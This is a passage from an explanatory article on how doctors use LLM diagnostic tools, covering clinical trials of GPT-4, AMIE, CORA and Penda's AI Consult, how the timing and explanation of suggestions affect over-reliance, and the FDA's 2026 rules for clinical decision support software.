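| ChatGPT in 2023, reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Prof. Valmed, first choice | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
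| ChatGPT-4o with students, first choice | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

We can't expect a tool to help much if it is no better than the people using it. Prof. Valmed did no better than the physicians in the control group, so copying its first answer every time would not have helped them. A comparison of two tools in Marburg supports this more directly. According to Roemer and colleagues, an earlier trial had used the same three cases to test medical students with Ada, a symptom checker from before the LLM era. Ada did not significantly improve the students' accuracy, while ChatGPT-4o more than doubled it.

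But the strength of the model does not explain why GPT-4 helped physicians less than AMIE did. GPT-4 alone scored 18 percentage points higher than physicians working without it, a wider gap than the one between AMIE alone and doctors using search. Using GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by about a ninth of that gap, while using AMIE raised doctors' scores by about half of theirs.

How people used the tools may account for some of this. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the physicians in their trial had to write their own. More than half of those physicians had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. AMIE's users had the whole case loaded in advance, and the staff in Marburg made students repeat the step if they entered an incomplete case or the wrong prompt. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it from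 the GPT-4 trial is weak. Regular LLM users seemed to gain 5 points and the others nothing, but both estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

Medical knowledge matters as well as skill with the tool. A student can reject juvenile arthritis only if she knows, or thinks to ask, how young a patient must be for that diagnosis. Roemer and colleagues cite mixed results from a trial by Liu and colleagues. Lung specialists with an LLM did no better than the model alone, but moderately experienced endocrinology doctors with an LLM outperformed it.

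How much a tool appears to help also depends on the task. A doctor who can list ten diagnoses can add the tool's suggestion without giving up her own first idea, but if she can name only one, she has to decide that the tool is right and she is wrong. Doctors using AMIE made large gains on the whole list, but their first choices were only very slightly better than those of doctors using search. The results for Prof. Valmed are similar, though less certain. The students' first choices, however, improved greatly, perhaps because many had no strong candidate of their own to give up.

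The scoring in the GPT-4 trial may have widened the gap between the physicians and the model. Graders gave no points for reasoning that a physician had not written down, and physicians had about ten minutes per case if they wanted to finish all six. An LLM can easily write out findings for and against each diagnosis, so some of its lead could reflect fuller answers rather than better judgment.

### Whether the tool should decide more

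When doctors with a tool score below the tool alone, perhaps the tool should decide more. Doctors using AMIE could see its suggestions and still left out correct ones. In interviews, they said they discarded suggestions that seemed wrong or irrelevant. If that filtering had worked well, their lists should have been more appropriate than AMIE's, but the specialists rated AMIE's lists higher, at 4.34 out of 5 compared with 4.06. The case for letting the tool decide more may be stronger with newer models, since the LLM that Brodeur and colleagues tested outscored senior emergency physicians at triage.

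The opposing argument is that the tests leave out much of what doctors contribute. Before AMIE had any text to read, someone had to examine each patient, decide which questions to ask and choose which findings to record. McDuff and colleagues point out that nobody would have such a concise and complete account when a patient first arrives. They are very cautious about using their results to draw conclusions about AMIE as a standalone tool.

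A weakness of this argument is that the doctors in the AMIE study scored lower than the tool even though they could see the images and tables in each case report and AMIE received only the main text. However, a printed scan is a poor substitute for being able to question a patient.

The disagreement depends largely on how often a decisive finding is not entered into the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that when all the important findings are entered, the tool is right for 70% of patients and a doctor using it for 65%. When a decisive finding is left out, such as a swollen calf that suggests a clot, the tool is right for 40% and the doctor for 75%. If a decisive finding is left out for 1 patient in 20, the tool alone does better overall, by 68.5% to 65.5%. If it is left out for 1 in 5, the doctor does better, by 67% to 64%. The two are equally accurate at 1 in 8.

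In a test with written cases, that share is close to zero, so such tests can't show who would do better in a clinic, however many either side cites. The share can also change. A tool that asked about the patient's legs would learn of the swollen calf, and the balance would shift towards the tool.

There may also be ways to raise the low scores of assisted doctors while leaving the decision with them. The doctors using AMIE tended to stick to the lists they had written before they saw its suggestions, and McDuff and colleagues think their study's two-stage design may have made this worse. Several doctors also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards a wrong conclusion. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts, or building a tested prompt into the hospital's software so that doctors don't have to write one.

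### Results from ordinary clinics

The largest studies in real care come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician may want to read, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult gives alerts rather than ranked suggestions, but the studies show what can happen when clinicians use an LLM's diagnostic advice with real patients.

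Penda's first version was closer to the traditional design, because clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. A ranked list that appears only on request could have the same problem.

Korom and colleagues then studied the automatic version over 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to use it. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. About 5.5 fewer visits per 100 had a diagnostic error, which implies that clinicians without the tool made such an error in roughly a third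 of visits.

At first, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more of its red warnings than clinicians without it, who could not see the warnings and resolved them only by chance. The benefit grew after Penda began coaching clinicians and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

A later randomized trial had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report its results for 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of recording an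 appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for an appropriate treatment plan.

These reviews judged what clinicians wrote, and AI Consult checks the record and prompts clinicians to complete it, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Agweyu and colleagues also looked at specific decisions and found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or diagnosed malnutrition in children.

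An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. These findings support the case for giving the tool more influence. However, a panel that judges a visit afterwards may not know what the patient said or could afford, and written test cases have the same limitation.

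### From a better diagnosis to a healthier patient

AI Consult made no significant difference to Agweyu and colleagues' main measure, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The earlier study had a similar result. In its follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

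The raw rate of treatment failure in the trial was slightly lower in the group without the tool, but the number of patients in each group varied greatly between clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

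A real improvement in diagnosis could easily produce an effect too small for this trial to detect. Suppose the tool prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in ten of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent five or six failures per 1,000 patients, which is close to the trial's best estimate. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in ICT&Health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) that many primary care patients recover on their own or need little treatment. A wrong diagnosis may make no visible difference to these patients.

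Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than treatment failure but are even rarer. In the AI Consult group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare. Their own trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although reviewers attributed no serious events to the tool.

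Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that without AI Consult she would have missed a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, he might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and a trial with that follow-up would then have recorded no treatment failure.

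## How presentation and timing change reliance

Doctors can respond differently to the same list depending on when they see it and what appears beside it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using ChatGPT scored well below GPT-4 alone. Some of the same researchers later reused those cases to test whether a redesigned tool would close the gap.

### Whether the doctor or the tool goes first

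Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to list five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the model each case at the outset and could read its output before answering. The 43 doctors in the AI-second group first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then gave the model the case and their answers, read its reply, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the model could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's, with brief evidence for and against each.

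Blinded graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them, the final choice and the next steps:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The median score for AI alone was 89.5%, which is probably the source of the 90% in the paper's summary. Both AI groups scored clearly higher than doctors with ordinary resources. Neither group differed significantly from AI alone, but the AI-alone score came from only 30 responses.

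Doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's output did not score measurably better than those who saw it first, although answering first is supposed to protect a doctor's own judgment. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), as the researchers had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

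The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers. These doctors had looked at each case twice by the time they scored 82%, and a second look without AI might also have raised their scores a little. After they saw the model's reply, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so about one answer got worse for every four that improved.

Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but the doctors' experience with AI may also have contributed. About 32% of participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this one.

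Committing first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case in the AI-second group against 631 in the AI-first group, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who did not follow the steps, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 such patients in a day would need about half an hour more.

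### When the tool repeats the doctor's list

In the AI-second group, the prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues took 29 sets of answers that doctors had written unaided, each with three diagnoses, and looked for those diagnoses in the model's supposedly independent list. All three appeared in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when they checked lists from the AI-first group, where the model had not been given any doctor's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

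The researchers did this check after the trial, on only two of the six cases, and used another LLM to decide which phrases matched. But the gap for diagnoses is too large to dismiss easily, and it suggests that the doctor's answers made the model's list more like her own.

This weakens the main reason to ask for a second opinion. If the doctor treating the patient with chest pain enters pneumonia, bronchitis and asthma, and the model repeats all three, a list of five has room for only two new diagnoses, and embolism may not be one of them. She may also take the overlap as confirmation, even though the model is partly repeating what she entered. In a survey after the trial, 96% to 97% of the doctors agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence.

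Since an instruction in the prompt is evidently not enough, a developer could avoid the problem by generating the tool's list from the case alone, storing it, and showing it only after the doctor has committed to her own.

### Making the doctor think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these features than with ordinary explanations.

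The benefit was small, though, and did not significantly improve people's overall performance. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants liked the forcing designs least, even though those designs were better at preventing over-reliance. All the participants were non-experts doing a general task, so the experiment shows that forced reflection can reduce over-reliance, but not that it does so for doctors.

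Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three features meant to force more careful thinking failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who were less inclined to effortful thinking. Hospitals can't select only doctors who enjoy such thinking, and even those doctors may be less willing to do it at the end of a night shift.

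Forcing experts to reflect can also make them reject good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error in a larger set of decisions. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer from an LLM called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

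In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the correct answer in 110 of them. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17. These counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether committing to an answer before seeing CORA's helped or hurt.

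### Explanations attached to a wrong answer

Explanations should, in principle, let doctors spot bad AI suggestions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations of the predictions.

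Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had used. For a biased model, the heat map might highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

| Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
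|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and the interval for that gain (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. On these figures, a tool without explanations would do more harm than good if over a fifth of its predictions were biased. Explanations would raise that threshold to about a third, but this improvement is as uncertain as the 2.3-point gain.

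Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that pictures might explain a model's reasoning poorly and that text might work better.

A later experiment also found little benefit from showing doctors which parts of an image had influenced the AI. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and this explanation. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

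The sources shown by CORA were text, and they had a strong association with what physicians did. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
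| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Apparent support was a useful signal overall. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated it saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA's answer was wrong and appeared supported, physicians who had started with a correct answer gave it up about two times in three. The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the support was not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the change of mind.

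Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how much work it saves. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A doctor can quickly check a statement that the patient has no fever, but to check a heat map she has to read the X-ray herself and work out what the colours mean.

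### Evidence on every diagnosis, with no recommendation

Explanations usually justify the answer the tool has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller (no connection with the Randolph Miller who developed QMR) proposes a different design, which he calls evaluative AI. The doctor chooses which diagnosis to examine, and the tool supplies the evidence for and against it without recommending anything.

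His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool rules out four of seven possible diagnoses and highlights the other three without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then ask for the evidence for and against melanoma.

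Tim Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives evidence only for its own first choice does not help a doctor who works this way to test her idea. Miller thinks probabilities can also cause fixation, because the highest number works much like a recommendation.

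QMR's critique of a suspected diagnosis was similar, but QMR also produced a ranked list, which the new proposal would leave out.

Le and colleagues, a group that includes Tim Miller, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula called the weight of evidence. For a finding *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is:

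log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*) ]

Evidence supports the hypothesis if its weight is positive and counts against it if its weight is negative. In the invented emergency department, 60% of patients with an embolism have low oxygen, compared with about 12% of the other patients. The ratio is 5 and its logarithm is positive, so low oxygen supports embolism.

One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third, which tested Miller's design, saw the evidence for each of the three prices but no answer.

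| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, person agreed with it | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Model right, person disagreed with it | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every option followed the model's errors much less often and took no longer, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also disagreed with the model somewhat more often when it was right. This trade-off was worthwhile in the experiment because the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong half the time. If these rates stayed the same, a tool that was right in more than about 76% of cases would produce more correct answers by simply showing its recommendation, even if everyone who avoided a wrong recommendation found the right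 answer.

Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

Developers have since applied the design to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a web application that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses, but it does not show that doctors diagnose better with the application. The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closer to a clinical test of the design, because doctors saw evidence for and against each diagnosis. But they also saw a ranked list, so it is unclear how much the evidence contributed.

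Tim Miller concedes that doctors who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that his design is likely to require more mental effort. He recommends it for important decisions that a person is accountable for and has time to consider, so it suits a puzzling case on a ward better than one in a crowded emergency department.

### Dangerous diseases and missing findings

A tool can also display dangerous diseases in a separate box, so that a doctor who stops reading after the first item still sees embolism. The harm rule could decide which diseases belong there. But a box meant to catch nearly every clot will mostly flag patients who don't have one. Suppose it shows embolism for 300 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain, including 45 of the 50 who have one. The doctor will find no clot in 85% of the patients it flags, and may stop taking it seriously. The empty box may also reassure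 her about the five patients whose clots it misses.

People can disregard a warning even when it is hard to miss, as Penda's clinicians did with some of AI Consult's red warnings.

A tool could also show which findings are missing. Suppose it gives a patient a 30% chance of embolism, and nobody has recorded whether her calf is swollen. If 40% of patients with an embolism have a swollen calf, compared with 4% of those without one, a swollen calf would raise her chance to 81% and a normal one would lower it to 21%. If the screen showed "calf not examined", the doctor would know that a ten-second check could change the order of the list. Otherwise, the doctor may assume that the 30% already takes the calf into account. A tool that treats "not recorded" as "absent" would make this worse by showing 21% before anyone had looked.

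When the tool lists the findings it used, the doctor can correct them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model listed a fever for a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. One doctor challenged this, and the model withdrew the claim. The doctor could catch the error only because the model had included the finding in its output instead of adjusting its list of diagnoses without showing why.

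### Whether regular use weakens a doctor's skill

Doctors who always start from a tool's list may get worse at making their own. Everett and colleagues name this loss of skill as a risk of over-reliance, but an hour-long experiment can't detect it. Researchers would have to test doctors without the tool before and after months of regular use, and compare them with doctors who had not used it.

A hospital that tracked only assisted accuracy could miss the decline. In the earlier example of a tool with 80% coverage, halving the doctor's recovery rate would lower her assisted accuracy only from 58% to 57%. The decline would become apparent when the software was down or when a patient had a disease the tool did not include.

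Commit-first designs might slow this loss of skill, since the doctor has to produce her own list for every patient. Le and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed cognitive forcing partly to help people learn from the AI. If committing first does preserve skill, the extra minute or two per case has a benefit that a trial of accuracy would not measure.

### One patient in two layouts

A ranked layout for the patient with chest pain is short:

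1. Pneumonia, 53%
2. Pulmonary embolism, 30%
3. Muscle strain, 17%

A busy doctor may read "pneumonia, 53%", decide it fits and prescribe antibiotics. Her guess about the most likely disease is reasonable, but she leaves a clot untreated in about 30 of every 100 such patients. Nothing on the screen prompts her to order a scan or examine the patient's legs.

The second layout follows Tim Miller's proposal, with the diagnoses in alphabetical order and no probabilities. Each number is how common the finding is among patients with that disease, divided by how common it is among patients with the other two:

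| Diagnosis | Low oxygen | Sharp pain on breathing | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | Against (0.1) | Against (0.5) | Heavy lifting |
| Pneumonia | For (6.1) | For (1.5) | Fever, cough |
| Pulmonary embolism | For (5.0) | For (2.1) | Swollen calf, recent surgery |

This doctor is less likely to overlook embolism, and the last column shows her what to check. But if she multiplies the numbers in each row to compare the evidence, she gets about 10 for embolism and about 9 for pneumonia, so she may conclude that embolism is more likely. Pneumonia is still the more likely diagnosis because it is three times as common as embolism in this department, which the ratios don't take into account. The house-price experiment could not reveal this error because the researchers had made the three price groups equally common.

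If she responds by ordering a scan, the mistake does little harm, because a scan was sensible anyway. But if the scanner is busy and she starts a drug for clots instead of antibiotics, about 53 of every 100 such patients will have pneumonia and go without the treatment they need, while taking a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The tool could reduce this risk without giving percentages by adding that pneumonia is three times as common here.

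## When the law treats a list differently from an answer

In the United States, a program that shows a doctor several possible diagnoses can avoid regulation as a medical device, while a program that shows only one diagnosis from the same findings may not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this distinction strictly in 2022 and relaxed it in January 2026. The European Union regulates both kinds of program.

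### The four US criteria

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and the maker may then need the FDA's permission to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets:

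1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test equipment, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

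The form of the output matters because of how the FDA interprets criterion 3. The agency takes "recommendations" to mean information and options that a professional can weigh with whatever else she knows. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not meet the criterion. A list of possible diagnoses does, ranked or not, as long as the maker does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The criterion does not mention lists, and the guidance is not binding, so a maker can argue for a different reading of the law.

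The criteria depend on what the maker intends, so a ranked list can keep its exemption even if doctors always accept the first item.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one selected answer "rather than a list of options or complete information" (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction.

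| Output or use | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of options | Meets criterion 3 | Meets criterion 3 |
| One option, though others are appropriate | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3 |
| One option, and no other is appropriate | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | No enforcement where a single score is appropriate |
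| Time-critical decision | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 4 |

Software that gives a single recommendation still fails criterion 3, as FDA officials confirmed in a public briefing on 11 March (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). It therefore remains a device, but under a new policy of "enforcement discretion" the FDA has chosen not to regulate it if it meets the other three criteria. Some law firms describe the change as larger than it is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* both treat such software as potentially exempt from the definition of a device.

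This still gives lists a legal advantage. If a tool meets all four criteria, the government can bring it back under device law only if, after a comment period, it issues a formal order finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA can withdraw its discretion without such an order. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) notes that it could do so for one product or a whole category.

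The change to risk scores also affects ranked lists. The 2022 guidance treated a risk probability for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output. This did not necessarily disqualify a list of three diagnoses with a probability for each, but it gave a cautious developer reason to leave the percentages out. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has deleted the 2022 statement and now includes several risk scores among its examples of software it will not regulate.

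### A differential diagnosis with one item

One of the FDA's new examples is very close to a ranked-suggestion tool. The software uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a health professional a differential diagnosis. It may show several diagnoses, or only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The professional reviews, revises and finalises the result. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but it would regulate software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals.

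The 6 January version almost certainly included this example. The only change the FDA recorded for 29 January was on later pages, where it deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. DLA Piper's 15 January summary also includes two distinctive phrases from the example, "definitive diagnosis" and "signal-level inputs".

At the March briefing, officials said the software in this example fails criterion 3 but benefits from enforcement discretion. This implies that a tool which sometimes shows a single diagnosis depends on the FDA's discretion, while one that always shows at least two could qualify for the exemption itself. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, written by a clinician at a regulatory consultancy, concludes that the FDA still expects a list but accepts that some lists will have only one item.

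The FDA does not put a number on "highly improbable", but a 29.8% chance of embolism is clearly too high. The conformal list with 80% coverage showed only pneumonia for the patient with chest pain, so it would not fit the example. A developer therefore can't justify a one-item list by its coverage guarantee, which holds only on average.

A diagnosis can also be improbable and still worth showing. Suppose another patient has a 95% chance of pneumonia and a 3% chance of embolism. Many people would call 3% highly improbable, but with the harms assumed earlier, embolism belongs on the list whenever its probability is above 2.5%. The FDA's broader phrase, "clinically appropriate", allows developers to consider how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be. A developer who relied only on "highly improbable", which covers just probability, could drop the diagnosis the doctor most needs to rule out.

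### The patient with chest pain in four situations

Suppose a tool gives the same ranked list, with pneumonia first, embolism second and muscle strain third, in four different situations:

| Situation | Criteria failed | Is the tool a device? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor enters symptoms and laboratory values, and has time to check the list | None, if the tool explains its basis | No |
| The software analyses a chest scan | 1 and 2 | Yes |
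| The maker intends the list for an emergency decision | 4 | Yes |
| The patient uses the tool herself | 3 | Yes |

The doctor can include the patient's oxygen level in the findings she enters, because the FDA does not generally count vital signs taken at separate moments as a pattern. If the hospital connected the tool to a continuous oxygen monitor, the tool would fail criterion 1. The FDA also counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from a patient's record as a pattern, so a developer could turn an exempt tool into a device by giving it more of the same data.

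Software that analyses the chest scan is a device, whatever the format of its output. The FDA's examples of devices include software that gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses for an abnormality in an image. This software fails criteria 1 and 2, but the FDA does not mention criterion 3, so the list is apparently acceptable as an output. If a radiologist reads the scan instead and the tool uses her written report, that report counts as medical information and the tool could be exempt, even though the doctor might see an identical list.

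In an emergency, criterion 4 is the obstacle because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the list. It is less clear what counts as an emergency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Officials said at the briefing that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. They also said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails criterion 4, but that not every recommendation about harm within 24 hours does. A tool sold to help doctors decide immediately whether to treat an embolism would very probably be a device, but one sold for evaluating stable patients might not be, even if both were used in the same emergency department.

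If the patient enters her own symptoms at home, the tool fails criterion 3 however many diagnoses it shows, because she is not a health professional. The FDA does not regulate all such tools, since under other policies it leaves some software for patients alone. Covington notes that the boundary between those symptom checkers and regulated tools is still uncertain. Treating patients differently from doctors makes sense, because participants in the Oxford study often left out relevant conditions that a chatbot had mentioned.

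The list format therefore determines the outcome only in the first situation. In the other three, a tool would be a device whether it showed one diagnosis or ten.

### Whether an LLM's list allows independent review

The FDA recommends that makers meet criterion 4 by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. The warning "calf not examined" would do this. Makers can use other approaches that also let the professional review the basis for the recommendations.

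Two of the FDA's examples show that a list can fail this criterion. One program lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because the doctor can't see which information from the record it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or what influenced the result. The other program ranks treatments for depression. It discloses the patient information it uses, but it fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient.

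At the briefing, officials said that software based on an LLM may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review, but they did not describe an LLM product that does. The order of an LLM's list is hard to explain. A tool that uses Bayes' rule can show that it ranked embolism below pneumonia because pneumonia is three times as common in this department. An LLM that writes its list in a single pass has no such calculation to show. It can write a reason for each diagnosis and, with retrieval, cite a guideline. The doctor can check those reasons against the patient's findings, but the reasons may not be what led the model to put pneumonia first.

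The guidance supports two readings of how much explanation is enough. The FDA wants the professional to understand how the software's logic applied to her patient, which would be hard to show with a single-pass LLM. But it also accepts a summary of the general approach, and gives AI techniques as an example. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 version calls for less detailed disclosure than developers had expected. On the more lenient reading, an LLM that shows the findings it used, gives evidence for and against each diagnosis and links to its sources has a reasonable chance of meeting the criterion.

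General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Hardian Health gives the example of OpenEvidence, an LLM tool that answers doctors' medical questions. A doctor can enter a patient's details and ask for a single diagnosis, so the developer can't ensure that the output is always a list. According to Covington, the FDA has not directly addressed chatbots for clinicians.

A doctor may misjudge a suggestion even when she can review the basis for it, as the study of CORA suggests. The FDA says developers may need usability tests to show that they meet criterion 4, but officials had no specific recommendations about what to test. A test of whether doctors understand an explanation would be easy to pass. A more informative test would include some wrong suggestions and measure how often doctors reject them.

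### Artificial choices and over-reliance

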